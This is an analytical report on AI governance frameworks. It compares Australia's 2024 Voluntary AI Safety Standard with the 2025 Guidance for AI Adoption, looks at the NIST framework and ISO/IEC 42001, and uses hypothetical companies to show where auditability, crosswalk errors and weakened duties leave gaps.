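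| SafeZone's recall is greater than 0.9 | Test results | Yes, if both accept the staged hazards as realistic |

The checks that auditors can most easily agree on are often the least informative about safety. An auditor can confirm from a signature that someone approved the chatbot, but not that the approval was sensible. It matters much more whether the approval criteria are adequate, and two careful, honest auditors could disagree about that.

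Even a numerical criterion can be ambiguous. SafeZone's speech criterion of 90 per cent "across different accents" could mean 90 per cent for each accent or 90 per cent on average. Suppose that 80 per cent of commands come from workers with the most common accent, and the system understands 97 per cent of those but only 65 per cent of the rest. The average is 90.6 per cent. An auditor who used the average would pass the system, but one who checked each accent would fail it for the unfairness the criterion was supposed to address. ManufaxCo could have avoided the ambiguity by writing "for each accent".

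Australia's rules for its own government agencies are more detailed. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* requires agencies to keep the data for formal testing separate from the data used in development, give testers and developers a degree of independence from each other, and define pass and fail criteria for each test case. *Statement 27* requires them to test performance, including fairness, against metrics they defined beforehand.

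The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28*, on safety and reliability, requires agencies to test a system with incorrect or harmful inputs and to run it for long periods under extreme conditions. It recommends red teaming but does not require it. Two auditors would probably agree more often about these rules than about the 2024 standard, because the rules include more specific actions to check. They could still disagree about whether a system is good enough, because each agency again chooses its own metrics.

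### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Two documents that the department used as models have different structures and lead to similar difficulties.

| | 2024 standard | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 10 guardrails, 23 commitments, 116 practices | 4 functions, 19 categories, 72 subcategories | 7 clauses of requirements, plus 38 controls under 9 headings |
| Version | First version, 2024; replaced in October 2025 | Version 1.0, 2023; NIST is revising it | First edition, December 2023 |
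| Usual form of an item | An instruction to do something | A description of something already done | A requirement on the organisation's management system |

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the work of managing AI risk into four broad functions. "Govern" (19 subcategories) covers policies, roles and culture across the organisation. "Map" (18) covers understanding a system's purpose, setting and possible effects. "Measure" (22) covers testing and tracking, and "manage" (13) covers deciding what to do about the risks. An organisation can use the functions in almost any order, though NIST expects most to begin with "map" once governance is in place.

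NIST calls its categories and subcategories outcomes, and words them as things already done. Measure 2.11 is met when the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. An organisation can meet it even if the results are terrible, so it is a process requirement in the sense used above. Measure 2.6 comes closer to an outcome requirement, since it calls for a demonstration that the system is safe, that its remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that it can fail safely. But the organisation sets that tolerance itself under Map 1.5, much as it sets its own criteria under the Australian standard.

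NIST publishes a playbook with suggested actions for each subcategory. Organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" as they find useful, and NIST states that the playbook is not a checklist. Two auditors could therefore agree on every fact in a company's records and still have no basis for a pass or a fail. They would first need to agree with the company on which subcategories it had undertaken to meet.

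ISO/IEC 42001 is better suited to audits. Clauses 4 to 10 set requirements for the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Annex A lists 38 controls on subjects such as AI policy, data quality, event logs, assessment of a system's effects on people, and relations with suppliers. Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. An organisation compares the controls it has chosen with Annex A and gives reasons for any it leaves out, so a certificate does not mean it uses all 38. Standards Australia sells the same text for $242.18, and the European edition listed by Slovenia's standards institute, SIST (2026), is also identical.

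ISO (2023) states that the standard provides a way to manage risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". At ManufaxCo, an ISO auditor would check that the company had a verification and validation process, as control A.6.2.4 covers, and had followed it. The standard sets no minimum recall for a hazard detector.

The standards bodies have also tried to make auditors more consistent. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets additional requirements for the firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. IEC (2025) says the requirements support the "competence, consistency and reliability" of those firms. This should reduce disagreements that come from poor training or careless audits, but it can't settle whether 0.9 is high enough, because neither document contains a figure to compare it with.

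### Does this only produce paperwork?

Critics of process requirements can point out that a company with excellent documents and a dangerous product would do well in an audit, while a careful company that wrote little down would do badly. The 2024 standard is open to this criticism because more than half of its 116 practices contain the word "document" in some form. Critics can also find some support in the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, which states that an organisation that conforms can "generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability" (ISO, 2023). A company could put its effort into generating that evidence rather than into making its product safe.

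InfoGovANZ's *AI Testing Plan Template* (2025) shows how this might happen. Before a system goes live, all its acceptance criteria must be "met or risk-accepted at appropriate level". The form has spaces for signatures from the system owner and from reviewers in risk and compliance, privacy, information security and, where applicable, internal audit. If NewCo's chatbot failed its fairness test, a manager at the appropriate level could accept the risk, everyone could sign, and the chatbot could go live with its paperwork complete. This is looser than practice 4.3.3, which requires the system to meet every criterion before deployment.

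However, accepting a risk can be legitimate, and NIST lists it as a response alongside reducing, avoiding or transferring the risk. A hospital might reasonably accept a slightly high rate of false alarms from a system that detects more emergencies than the one it replaces. A strict rule could also encourage companies to choose easier criteria so that they never have to record a failure.

The main reply to the critics is that a government could not write good outcome requirements for every use of AI. A required recall of 0.9 doesn't clearly apply to NewCo's chatbot, and a limit on unequal discounts doesn't help in a warehouse. Some harms are also too rare to measure before deployment. A general standard can still make organisations choose a threshold, explain it and have a named person sign off on the result. An injured worker's lawyer or a new manager can then see what the company knew and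 who decided to go ahead.

That reply is convincing for practices such as 4.2.1, because a written threshold can turn out to be wrong or unmet. It is less convincing for practices that a company can satisfy with a general statement of good intentions. Practice 10.2.1, for instance, is to define and document the organisation's responsibility to ensure that AI does not undermine diversity, inclusion and fairness. NewCo could write that statement quickly, without using the chatbot.

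The order of the work also matters, because a company that writes its criteria after seeing the results can make almost any system pass, and its documents may look the same as honest ones. The Digital Transformation Agency addresses part of this problem by listing ways to reduce bias in testing, which include designing test cases before an agency builds the data, models and other components. An auditor can check the order from dated records. For a system it buys ready-made, NewCo could do the equivalent by writing down the acceptable difference in discounts before the supplier's first demonstration.

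## How ten guardrails were merged into six practices

The 116 practices in the 2024 standard gave auditors plenty to check, but they were a lot of work for a company of NewCo's size. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also said that an organisation had to adopt all ten guardrails to adopt the standard fully. A year later, the National AI Centre condensed the ten guardrails into six practices and told existing users that the new text included everything in the old one. The amount of work shrank much less than the number of headings, and the official table linking the old list to the new one contains many errors.

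### Why the centre revised the standard

The revision began as an extension. In late 2024 the centre started on the guidance for developers that the department had left out of the first version. By the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's own account, the people it consulted over the following year wanted different things:

- Technical experts, and professionals in companies that were further along with AI, valued the 2024 standard as a framework to compare their own procedures with.
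- Most industry stakeholders wanted something more accessible, actionable and streamlined, which non-technical staff could also use. The centre mentioned small and medium-sized businesses in particular.
- Some asked for more advice on buying AI systems and on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.

The centre gave no figures for any of this, so it is unclear how many small businesses asked for a shorter text. It also cited a survey in which confidence in responsible AI had fallen among organisations with 20 to 99 employees, a group that would include NewCo.

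Developers needed extra material, such as how to test a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities, which NewCo has no use for. Adding it to the 2024 standard would have lengthened an already long document when small businesses were asking for a shorter one. The centre therefore wrote two texts with the same six headings.

### A short text and a long text

The short text is *Foundations*. The long one is *Implementation practices*, which the National AI Centre later renamed "implementation guidance" and describes as support for organisations that are scaling up their use of AI or managing more complex systems. The centre also supplies templates for an AI policy and an AI register, and a screening tool for deciding how much oversight each use of AI needs.

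Different outside teams worked on the two texts. Gradient Institute's *New Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) says the research organisation developed *Foundations* and the templates with the centre. A privacy technology group at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, led the long text's work on transparency, explainability and AI-generated content, according to the agency's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*.

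The two levels differ in detail, as their treatment of complaints shows. *Foundations*, from the National Artificial Intelligence Centre, covers most of the subject in one action, 2.2. NewCo should set up channels through which people can report problems or challenge a decision, make the channels stronger where the possible harm is greater, and be able to put things right. The long text has six practices on complaints. NewCo would have to document how often and in how much detail it communicates with people who complain, give the staff who read complaints the power to start a remedy, and review all the complaints together for signs of a wider fault. The software firm would have to build the chatbot so that people can contest decisions through it.

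The two texts have the same six main headings but number the items under them differently. Action 1.3 in *Foundations* is to make a specific person accountable for every AI system, while section 1.3 of the long text is about training. A company that writes "1.3 completed" in its records should say which text it means.

### Did the load shrink?

For a beginner who uses *Foundations*, it did. For a company that uses the long text, the answer depends on what one counts.

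| | 2024 standard | *Foundations* | *Implementation practices* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main headings | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Sub-headings | 23 | None, apart from "getting started" and "next steps" | 21 |
| Numbered practices or actions | 116 | 30 | 74 |
| Bulleted or lettered items inside them | 42 | 0 | 77 |
| Separate items in total | 150 | 30 | 134 |

To avoid double counting, the last row counts each bulleted or lettered item separately and leaves out the practice that contains it. In the 2024 standard, 8 of the 116 practices contain a total of 42 such items, so the count is 116 − 8 + 42 = 150. In the long text, 17 of the 74 practices contain 77 items, so the count is 74 − 17 + 77 = 134.

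The long text has 40 per cent fewer headings than the old standard and 36 per cent fewer numbered practices, but only 11 per cent fewer separate items. Much of the shortening came from turning numbered practices into lettered items. The clearest case is practice 1.1.1, which is to settle and announce who is accountable for what. It has six lettered parts, and the centre matched it with eleven practices from five guardrails.

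A company that only deploys AI benefits more. The centre marked eleven of the 74 practices, and two lettered items elsewhere, as particularly relevant to developers. If NewCo leaves out those and the information that the 2024 standard expected developers to supply, its total falls by about a fifth, from 142 items to 114.

These totals are only a rough guide to effort, because filling in one field of an AI register may take a minute and a risk assessment may take a month, yet each counts as one item. Some items are also new in 2025, so the totals cannot show how much of the old content was kept.

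The National Artificial Intelligence Centre has also relaxed its expectations. In the web version of the long text, as of August 2026, it told readers to start with the areas that matter most to their systems and said they need not do everything at once. In October 2025, it gave that advice only in *Foundations*. This change probably reduces companies' workload more than merging the guardrails did, because a company can now follow the guidance in good faith with much of the list still undone.

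### Where each guardrail went

The table below is based on the centre's own matching of old and new practices, corrected by comparing the wording where that matching fails.

| 2024 guardrail | Numbered practices | Main destination | Parts that went elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | 21 | Practice 1 | Day-to-day human oversight (6); linking business targets to performance metrics (5) |
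| 2. Risk management | 12 | Practice 3 | Labels and watermarks (4); some impact assessment (2) |
| 3. Data governance and security | 14 | Practice 5 | Reporting of data breaches (3) |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | 15 | Practice 5 | Feedback channels and remedies (2) |
| 5. Human control | 8 | Practice 1 | Oversight requirements for each system (5); training of overseers (6) |
| 6. Telling people about AI | 12 | Practice 4 | Reports under the Online Safety Act (3) |
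| 7. Challenges and complaints | 5 | Practice 2 | The person accountable for complaints (1) |
| 8. Information for the supply chain | 5 | Practice 4 | Agreements on who monitors and who intervenes (1) |
| 9. Records | 8 | Practice 4 | Each system's scope (2); risk records (3); test records (5) |
| 10. Stakeholders, diversity and fairness | 16 | Practice 2 | Effects on existing social programmes (3); accessibility (4); stages that need human oversight (5) |

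The centre changed the guardrails in four ways, the simplest of which was merging. Practice 2, on understanding impacts, now includes both guardrail 7, on challenges to AI decisions, and guardrail 10, on consulting the people a system affects. This makes sense for NewCo because the customers it should consult before launch are the same people who may complain afterwards, and what they say at one stage is useful at the other.

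One guardrail, with 14 practices, covered only data governance and security. The centre merged 13 of these into two practices with ten lettered items in section 5.4, the last part of "Test and monitor". It moved the remaining one, on data breaches, to the section on incidents. Data governance and security fit only loosely under "Test and monitor". For example, checking whether a supplier had the right to use customers' chats as training data is neither testing nor monitoring, and a manager who reads only the six headings would not guess that it belongs there.

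The centre split up guardrail 5, which covered human control. The new practice 6 has nearly the same title, but the centre matched none of the guardrail's eight practices with it. The guardrail was mostly about who should be accountable for each system and what training people needed, and most of that moved to practice 1. The oversight requirements that a company should write before deployment moved to practice 5. Most of practice 6 is about other things, such as how to retire a system. NewCo's head of sales would have to read parts of practices 1, 5 and 6 to find out who may switch off the chatbot and when.

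The centre demoted record-keeping, which previously had its own guardrail, number 9, to let outsiders assess compliance. The AI register is now the first item under practice 4, though companies should still make it detailed enough for future assessments. It has eleven fields, as the old inventory did, and most are the same. Other record-keeping duties are spread across practices that include the word "document". In the introduction to *Foundations*, the centre also advises companies to document every activity they carry out, but only as unnumbered general advice.

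### Testing the official crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that shows which item of one framework corresponds to which item of another. The centre printed one at the back of the long text, with an entry for each of the 116 old practices. An entry fails the simplest possible test if it refers to something that is not in the new text. In the first edition, from October 2025, 20 of the 116 entries fail:

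- Eight refer only to practice numbers that do not exist, such as 2.4.2.
- Two give a range of numbers that runs past the end of a section.
- Eight give the number of a real practice but add a letter that it does not have.
- Two refer to a part of the introduction called "Documentation and record keeping", which is missing.

The eight in the first group can all be repaired by looking for the same subject and similar wording in the new text.

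| 2024 practice | Subject | Official match | Match by wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4.4 | Staff who read feedback can start a remedy | 2.3.4 | 2.2.4 |
| 6.1.5 | Deciding what to report under the Online Safety Act | 3.5.2 | 3.4.2 |
| 6.2.5 | Marking AI-generated content | 4.6.1–4 | 4.4.1 |
| 6.2.6 | Reporting safety measures under the same act | 3.5.2 | 3.4.2 |
| 7.1.5 | Reviewing challenges to the use of AI | 2.4.2 | 2.3.2 |
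| 8.1.1 | What developers tell deployers | 4.5.2 | 4.3.2 |
| 8.1.2 | What deployers tell developers | 4.5.4 | 4.3.3 |
| 9.2.4 | Technical details from the supplier | 4.5.1 | 4.3.1 |

Some of these matches are close to certain. Old practice 7.1.5 and new practice 2.3.2 both call for a process to evaluate "stakeholder contests of AI system use across the organisation", including concerns and requests for information. New practice 3.4.2, matched with old practice 6.1.5, is the only practice in the new text that mentions the Online Safety Act. Old practice 9.2.4 and new practice 4.3.1 both call for a company to document the technical details of a system or model, or to request them from its supplier.

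In these three cases, the first and last digits of the official number are correct, but the middle digit is too high, by one in practices 2 and 3 and by two in practice 4. Most likely, someone compiled the crosswalk from an earlier draft, and the centre later removed or combined some sub-headings without updating every entry. Other entries are correct under the final numbering, such as the one that matches old practice 8.1.4, on supplier contracts, with 4.3.4. This suggests someone updated part of the table.

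The same explanation accounts for some less obvious errors. About ten more entries point to a practice that exists but covers the wrong subject. The centre matched 1.2.10, on staff training, with 1.2.1, which is about accountability in the supply chain. It matched 8.1.3, on agreeing with suppliers on who monitors a system, with 1.3.1, which is about training. Both entries would have been right if the draft had sections 1.2 and 1.3 in the opposite order. Section 3.1 seems to have changed too. The crosswalk refers to "3.1.1 - 4", but the section now has only three practices, and the sentence about unacceptable uses that the centre matched with 3.1.2 is now part of 3.1.1.

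The PDF that the National Artificial Intelligence Centre was distributing in July 2026 reprints the crosswalk with the same errors. It also misnumbers the six practices in section 4.2 as 4.1.2 to 4.1.7, as the Centre's May 2026 edition did, so every reference to 4.2.1 or 4.2.2 matches no practice. This adds eleven failed entries, for a total of 31 out of 116.

The web version has the correct numbers in section 4.2 but replaces the letters with bullet points, so readers looking for item 5.4.2 e have to count to the fifth bullet. It also removes the number from the practice on supplier contracts and makes it the last bullet of 4.3.3, so the correct entry for 8.1.4 no longer works either.

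### Moving from the old list to the new one

Allens referred companies that had built their AI governance on the 2024 standard to the crosswalk, and described the mapping as helpful. About three in four entries in the first edition lead to a reasonable match, so it is helpful as a first draft, but a company can't safely copy the whole table into its compliance records.

Suppose NewCo has a spreadsheet that links each of the 116 old practices to its evidence. When its compliance manager follows the crosswalk to 2.4.2, she will see at once that the number is missing and look for the right one. The entry for 8.1.3 is more likely to mislead her. NewCo's evidence for that practice is an agreement that the software firm will watch the chatbot for faults. If she trusts the crosswalk, she will file the agreement under staff training. An auditor who checks the training records will then find a supplier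 contract, and NewCo will appear to have done nothing about practice 1.2.1, which the agreement would help to satisfy.

She would do better to compare the wording of each old practice with the new text and use the official match only as a hint. For a company with one chatbot, this might take a day or two. She should record each new practice's number, wording and edition in the spreadsheet. The date on the document will not identify the edition, because the July 2026 PDF is still dated October 2025. Contracts should also include the wording and edition, because a clause that obliges a supplier to "comply with practice 4.2.1" refers to the policy on telling people about AI in one edition, but no practice has that number in another.

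The crosswalk also covers only the numbered practices. In the 2024 standard, guardrails 2 to 10 each came with a box of advice on dealing with suppliers, and the centre gave no matches for those nine boxes. A company that used this advice to write its contracts will have to check them separately.

Readers can understand the practices without the crosswalk, but the governance professionals who use the long text have to show which evidence belongs to which requirement. They are also the readers most likely to have used the 2024 standard and to need the crosswalk. The errors in the crosswalk would be easy to fix.

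### Are six headings better than ten?

The case for a short list is that people will remember and use it. A manager can remember six headings in a meeting about a new chatbot and explain them to a board in a few minutes. A small company given 116 instructions may carry out none of them. Maddocks similarly described the aim of the new guidance as giving organisations resources they can easily implement.

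A shorter list can also be clearer. The 2024 standard covered accountability under several guardrails, so a company could write nearly the same sentence about the manager accountable for the chatbot in answer to 1.1.1, 5.1.1 and 9.2.6. Combining such practices saves work without losing much content.

There is little evidence that merging the guardrails improves uptake. The centre's consultation showed that businesses wanted a shorter text, but it did not test whether businesses given six practices do more than those given ten guardrails. A company may also remember the headings but do little to follow them.

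The main argument against a short list is that a subject without its own heading gets less attention. Data governance, record-keeping and complaints each had a guardrail in 2024, but none appears in the titles of the six practices. Most people in a company will probably see only those titles, on a slide or in a policy summary. If a manager divides the work by heading, the person responsible for "Test and monitor" may be a software tester who knows nothing about privacy law, even though section 5.4 includes privacy.

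A short list can also make duties hard to see. Action 5.4 in *Foundations*, which the centre included among the first steps for beginners, is to extend the company's data governance and cybersecurity practices to its AI systems. The centre assumes that the company already has such practices, and a business with 50 employees may not. The long text breaks the same subject into ten items, including one on copyright and other rights to use data and one on detecting leaks of personal information. If NewCo used only the short list, it could mark 5.4 as done after a minor security change and miss most of these items.

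Practices that bundle several duties are also harder to audit. When each duty had its own number, an auditor could pass or fail it separately. A company that has named someone to oversee testing but nobody to oversee complaints has met part of practice 1.1.1, and an auditor who reports one result per numbered practice would have to pass or fail the whole practice. The auditor can avoid this by reporting on each lettered item, but then the list is almost as long as it was in 2024.

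On balance, the two-level format suits small companies, which were never likely to work through 116 practices. The merger's benefit to large companies is less clear. They still have 134 items to consider, and they must also work out where the old ones went. They could recover most of the lost emphasis by listing the long text's 21 sub-headings under the six titles on the slide. The sub-headings, which include the register, the complaints process, and data and cybersecurity, fit on one page.

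## What a revision keeps, weakens, drops and adds

The long text of the 2025 guidance largely covers the subjects of the 2024 standard but omits some of its rules for companies, including several that made the standard easier to check. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre nevertheless told users of the 2024 standard that "all practices have now been integrated" into that text. Even an accurate crosswalk cannot show whether a new practice requires as much as the old one did, because it only shows where each subject went.

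### A test for losses

A revision has lost something if an organisation could satisfy the new text without satisfying the old one. It has added something if the reverse is possible.

| Could a company satisfy the new text and breach the old? | Could it satisfy the old text and breach the new? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | A merger or a change of wording |
| Yes | No | A loss |
| No | Yes | An addition |
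| Yes | Yes | A loss and an addition |

The 2024 standard had one practice for naming a competent person accountable for each AI system and another for documenting that person. The 2025 text merges their content into practices 1.1.1 and 1.1.2. By following those two, NewCo would also meet both of the old practices.

A revision weakens a duty if the new text still covers the subject but requires less, and drops the duty if nothing in the new text covers the subject.

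The test is fair only if the reader searches the whole new text, since a duty may have moved. The reader should also compare texts of the same kind. The ten-page *Foundations* would fail the test on almost every point, but the centre made its claim only about the long text. The test also cannot show whether a loss matters, because a company may be no less safe without a duty that was useless.

### Were all the practices integrated?

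A claim about all 116 practices is false if even one fails the test. At least eight fail, as does one word in a heading.

| Subject | 2024 standard | 2025 long text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criteria | Measurable criteria for each harm, with thresholds, in a registry that gives the reasons for them (4.2.1) | Clear criteria that reflect the intended use, context and risks (5.1.2), listed in the AI register (4.1.1) | Weakened |
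| Test methods | Test data that the developer did not use in training; red teaming for general-purpose AI (4.3.1) | Methods that reflect the use, context and risks (5.1.2); red teaming as an example for developers (5.3.1) | Weakened |
| Approval | The system meets every criterion before deployment (4.3.3) | The accountable person authorises deployment and gives reasons, based on the test results (5.1.5) | Weakened, but with a new duty to give reasons |
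| Audits | The development team should not lead them (4.5.1) | The company holds audits when the risk requires them (5.3.3) | Weakened for some systems |
| Expected use | The deployer tells its suppliers (8.1.2) | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Who monitors and who intervenes | The deployer agrees this with its suppliers (8.1.3) | The company identifies, documents and communicates it (1.2.1) | Weakened |
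| Monitoring logs | The company keeps logs that an auditor can examine (4.4.3) | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Versions and security of documents | The company manages them (4.1.3) | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Accountability process | The company publishes it (heading of guardrail 1) | The company communicates who is accountable (1.1.1) | Dropped, if headings count |

**Acceptance criteria.** Under the 2024 standard, NewCo had to explain why it would accept different discounts in up to one of 500 pairs of test conversations. Under the 2025 guidance, it can enter that limit in its AI register without giving reasons. It could also choose the criterion "the chatbot treats men and women fairly", which is clearly worded but has no threshold. The centre still expects criteria to reflect the risks the company has identified, so NewCo could not ignore discrimination altogether. But an auditor would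 no longer have a written explanation to compare with the test results.

The change to approvals is more serious. Suppose the chatbot fails its fairness test a day before the product launch. The head of sales writes that the launch cannot wait, signs the authorisation and puts the chatbot online. This breaches practice 4.3.3 of the old standard, under which the chatbot would have stayed offline, but it complies with practice 5.1.5 of the new guidance unless NewCo's own risk rules class the failure as unacceptable. One advantage of the new practice is that she has to put her reasons in writing, which might embarrass her later.

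The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wanted audit teams to have enough independence, expertise and authority to be impartial. The 2025 practice on audits contains none of those words. The centre's glossary defines an audit as "an internal or (independent) external evaluation", which seems to require independence only of external auditors. ManufaxCo could therefore let the team that built its hazard detector audit it, unless the company had classed the detector as needing enhanced practices.

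The revision strengthened independent checks for general-purpose AI systems, such as NewCo's chatbot, but weakened them for some narrow ones. Practice 5.3.2 calls for an independent review of test methods and results for every general-purpose system, and for other uses that need enhanced practices. The reviewers may come from inside or outside the company. In 2024, NewCo would have needed an independent team only if it had decided that the risk justified an audit.

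**Expected use.** Under the 2024 standard, deployers had to tell their suppliers how they expected to use the system and report any unexpected bias, faults or incidents. The 2025 version drops the expected use but keeps the other requirements. NewCo still has to document its intended uses for itself under practice 2.1.4, but it could do that without telling the software firm that the chatbot will handle discount codes during a big promotion. The firm might then test the chatbot only on questions about deliveries and returns.

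The centre also softened the duty to share the other two. The department wrote that deployers "are required to share" the information, and allowed for privacy when they reported bias. The centre asks them to share as much as possible while protecting privacy and commercially sensitive information. This gives a deployer more room to withhold details of an embarrassing failure from its supplier by calling them commercially sensitive.

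**Agreements with suppliers.** Practice 1.2.1 replaces "agree" with "communicate", so NewCo no longer needs the software firm's agreement. NewCo could satisfy the practice by writing in its records that the firm monitors the chatbot and emailing the firm a copy, even if the firm never accepted the job.

The heading of Guardrail 1 was an instruction to "establish, implement and publish" an accountability process, but none of the guardrail's 21 numbered practices mentioned publishing. They called for documentation and communication, often to staff and contractors. A company could therefore follow all 21 practices and still breach the heading by keeping the whole process private. The centre's crosswalk matched only the numbered practices with the new text, so it could not show that "publish" had been dropped.

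This counts as a loss if the heading was a duty rather than a summary. The heading is more naturally read as a duty, because full adoption meant adopting all ten guardrails, and the headings are the guardrails. But it was a weak duty, because nothing under the heading explained what to publish or where.

The loss of the practices on logs and document versions looks accidental. They are the two practices that the crosswalk matches with a missing part of the introduction. The centre probably planned to include that part and then left it out.

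### The procurement boxes and the worked examples

Seven of the nine boxes of supplier advice in the 2024 standard called for contract terms on matters such as the supplier's data practices or the process for handling contested decisions, and an eighth called for an agreement on monitoring. The 2025 long text has only one practice on the contents of supplier contracts, 4.3.4, which covers the information the two sides will share. NewCo could follow it and still have no contract terms on complaints, human oversight or data security.

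This is odd, because people consulted had asked for more advice on buying AI. The centre moved some material into the practices and improved part of it. Under practice 5.1.4, for example, a deployer that relies on a supplier's tests should also make sure the tests fit its own acceptance criteria, whereas the old standard only called for it to request the methods and results. The centre promised to expand its tools and resources over the following 12 months, so it may have meant to cover procurement separately.

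The four worked examples in the 2024 standard filled 13 pages. They covered the chatbot, the facial recognition system, the warehouse alarms and a system that recommends products to customers. The last example included a court case in which a business had to pay a large penalty over similar technology. The long text replaces the worked examples with single sentences, such as one about a large retailer that uses facial recognition to identify shoplifters.

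The test for losses cannot detect the removal of the examples, because nobody can breach an example. But the examples contained all the numerical criteria in the 2024 standard, including the warehouse's minimum recall of 0.9. A manager who reads only the 2025 long text will find an instruction to define clear acceptance criteria but no finished example. The long text also omits EcoRetail, the company that examined an AI system and decided not to buy it.

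### What the centre added

The 2025 guidance adds a good deal that the 2024 standard lacks. Suppose NewCo's chatbot gives dangerous advice and a customer is badly hurt. Under the 2024 standard, NewCo would have to tell its supplier about the incident. It could then compensate the customer and tell nobody else, unless a law required a report. Practice 3.4.1 of the 2025 guidance is to track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to "relevant regulators and/or the public" within a reasonable time.

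The same practice covers near misses, but the centre calls reporting them "good practice", so a company that does not report them breaches nothing. The near misses in ManufaxCo's warehouse would probably fall under this advice. Compliance is hard to check even for serious incidents, because the centre does not define them, set a deadline or say which regulator is relevant. The wording "and/or" also seems to allow a company to report only to a regulator, without telling the public.

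Practice 5.3.1 asks developers of general-purpose AI to run safety evaluations that "scale with model capabilities", so that more capable models go through more demanding tests. The centre's examples include tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, whether it gives out information useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether users can trick it into ignoring its restrictions. NewCo does not need these tests for a shop chatbot, but the company that trained the underlying model might. The centre does not explain how to measure capability or at what level each test becomes necessary.

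The section on decommissioning, 6.2, applies to every company. The 2024 standard mentioned the end of a system's life only briefly, in a procurement box. Now a company should decide in advance:

- what would justify shutting a system down, and who would oversee it
- whether an essential service depends on the system
- how to recover, return or delete its data, and which records to keep
- how to tell customers, staff and suppliers, and how those people can raise concerns
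- what will replace the system, or keep critical work going without it

At NewCo, someone would have to make sure enough staff could answer customers if the chatbot went offline during the product launch. They would also have to keep the conversation logs that customers with open complaints might need.

The most confusing addition is item h of practice 4.3.2, "restricted and managed access to model weights and other associated artefacts". Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The item probably means that developers should control who can get the weights. But it appears in a list of information that developers should share with deployers, so it could also mean that developers should give deployers some controlled access. A developer could therefore claim to comply either by keeping its weights secret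 or by sharing them with selected customers.

In smaller additions, the centre said companies should consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and watch for leaks of personal information. It also separated model developers from system developers in its definitions, which can change who should carry out a practice without changing the practice itself.

### From "safety standard" to "guidance for adoption"

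When the Voluntary AI Safety Standard became the Guidance for AI Adoption, the title lost the words "voluntary", "safety" and "standard". Removing "standard" and "voluntary" is easy to defend. The 2024 document was not a formal standard, so "guidance" describes it better, and "guidance" already implies that following it is optional.

Replacing "safety" with "adoption" suggests that a company has already decided to use AI, rather than that it should use AI only if it can do so safely. The stated reasons for following the document changed in the same direction. The department listed protecting people and communities from harm. The centre's reasons include giving leaders the confidence to adopt AI on a larger scale, so that their organisations can "more confidently experiment and take risks".

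The advice on assessing risk changed in the same way. In 2024 the department warned companies not to let the benefits of AI distract them from its potential harms. The 2025 long text drops this warning, and under practice 3.2.3 companies should consider the consequences of not deploying a system as well as the risks of deploying it. That is sensible advice for a hospital whose current method misses emergencies. At NewCo, it could also help the head of sales argue for launching a chatbot that had failed a test, because the company would lose sales every day it waited.

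The contrast has limits. The 2024 standard also promoted AI, projecting that AI and automation could add $170 billion to $600 billion to Australia's economy. The 2025 guidance states that its practices prioritise safety and preventing harm, and it tells companies to identify unacceptable uses. A company that follows it closely could still decide not to use AI. The new title mostly affects people who read only the title, and they may include many of the managers deciding how much time to spend on the guidance.

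### Was the Australian revision worth it?

The centre said it revised the text to streamline it, remove redundant language and include developers. Some of the cuts fit those reasons. The 2024 inventory of AI systems already had a field for acceptance criteria and test results, so a separate registry of criteria meant a small company would keep the same information in two places. Companies can also still go beyond the shorter text. NewCo can keep its registry, and a large company that wants detailed requirements can use ISO/IEC 42001.

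But redundancy does not explain the losses in the table. No other practice required reasons for the criteria, a pass on every criterion before deployment, or an audit led by someone other than the developers. Saving space does not explain them either, because the centre could have kept each rule in a sentence, and it found room for most of a page on decommissioning. The lost rules help outsiders catch a company that is fooling itself, and they are the ones a busy company is most likely to skip when nobody asks for them.

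The claim that everything was integrated makes the problem worse. A compliance manager who believes this claim has no reason to look for what is missing, and may delete the old audit rule from company policy when she updates the references. The centre could correct this by publishing a short list of the practices it weakened or dropped. Until it does, a company that used the 2024 standard should keep the old rules on criteria, approvals and audits in its own policies.

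### The order to revise the NIST framework

In the United States, the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directed the Department of Commerce, through NIST, to revise the AI Risk Management Framework by deleting references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. The instruction appears under a heading about free speech and American values in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan in an online archive of AI policy. The plan argues that government policy must not interfere with free expression, and that the AI the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

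The order is about references, while the test for losses is about duties, so NIST could delete a reference without removing a duty. For example, Govern 3 is the category in the framework that gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk. NIST could delete those words and still ask for a team with varied experience, or it could delete the whole category. Measure 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias, mentions none of the three subjects, so NIST could leave it unchanged. An American company in NewCo's position would then still have to check whether its chatbot favoured men.

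Some passages are harder to classify. The executive summary includes a warning that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" for individuals and communities. An official could read this as a reference to diversity and equity or as an ordinary description of a faulty product.

Nobody can apply the test yet because NIST has not finished the revision. In August 2026, the online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) still showed the old executive summary, below a notice that a revision was in progress. No revised framework appears to have come out by early December. For more than a year, companies have known which subjects NIST will remove, but not which duties it will remove with them.

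NIST has meanwhile published several documents related to the framework. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft on managing the cybersecurity risks of AI, with 45 days for comments (National Law Review). In April 2026 it published a concept note on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework* page). In July it released draft templates for describing AI systems to the public, which it plans to pass to a standards body after more consultation (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation*, 2026). In August it proposed a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

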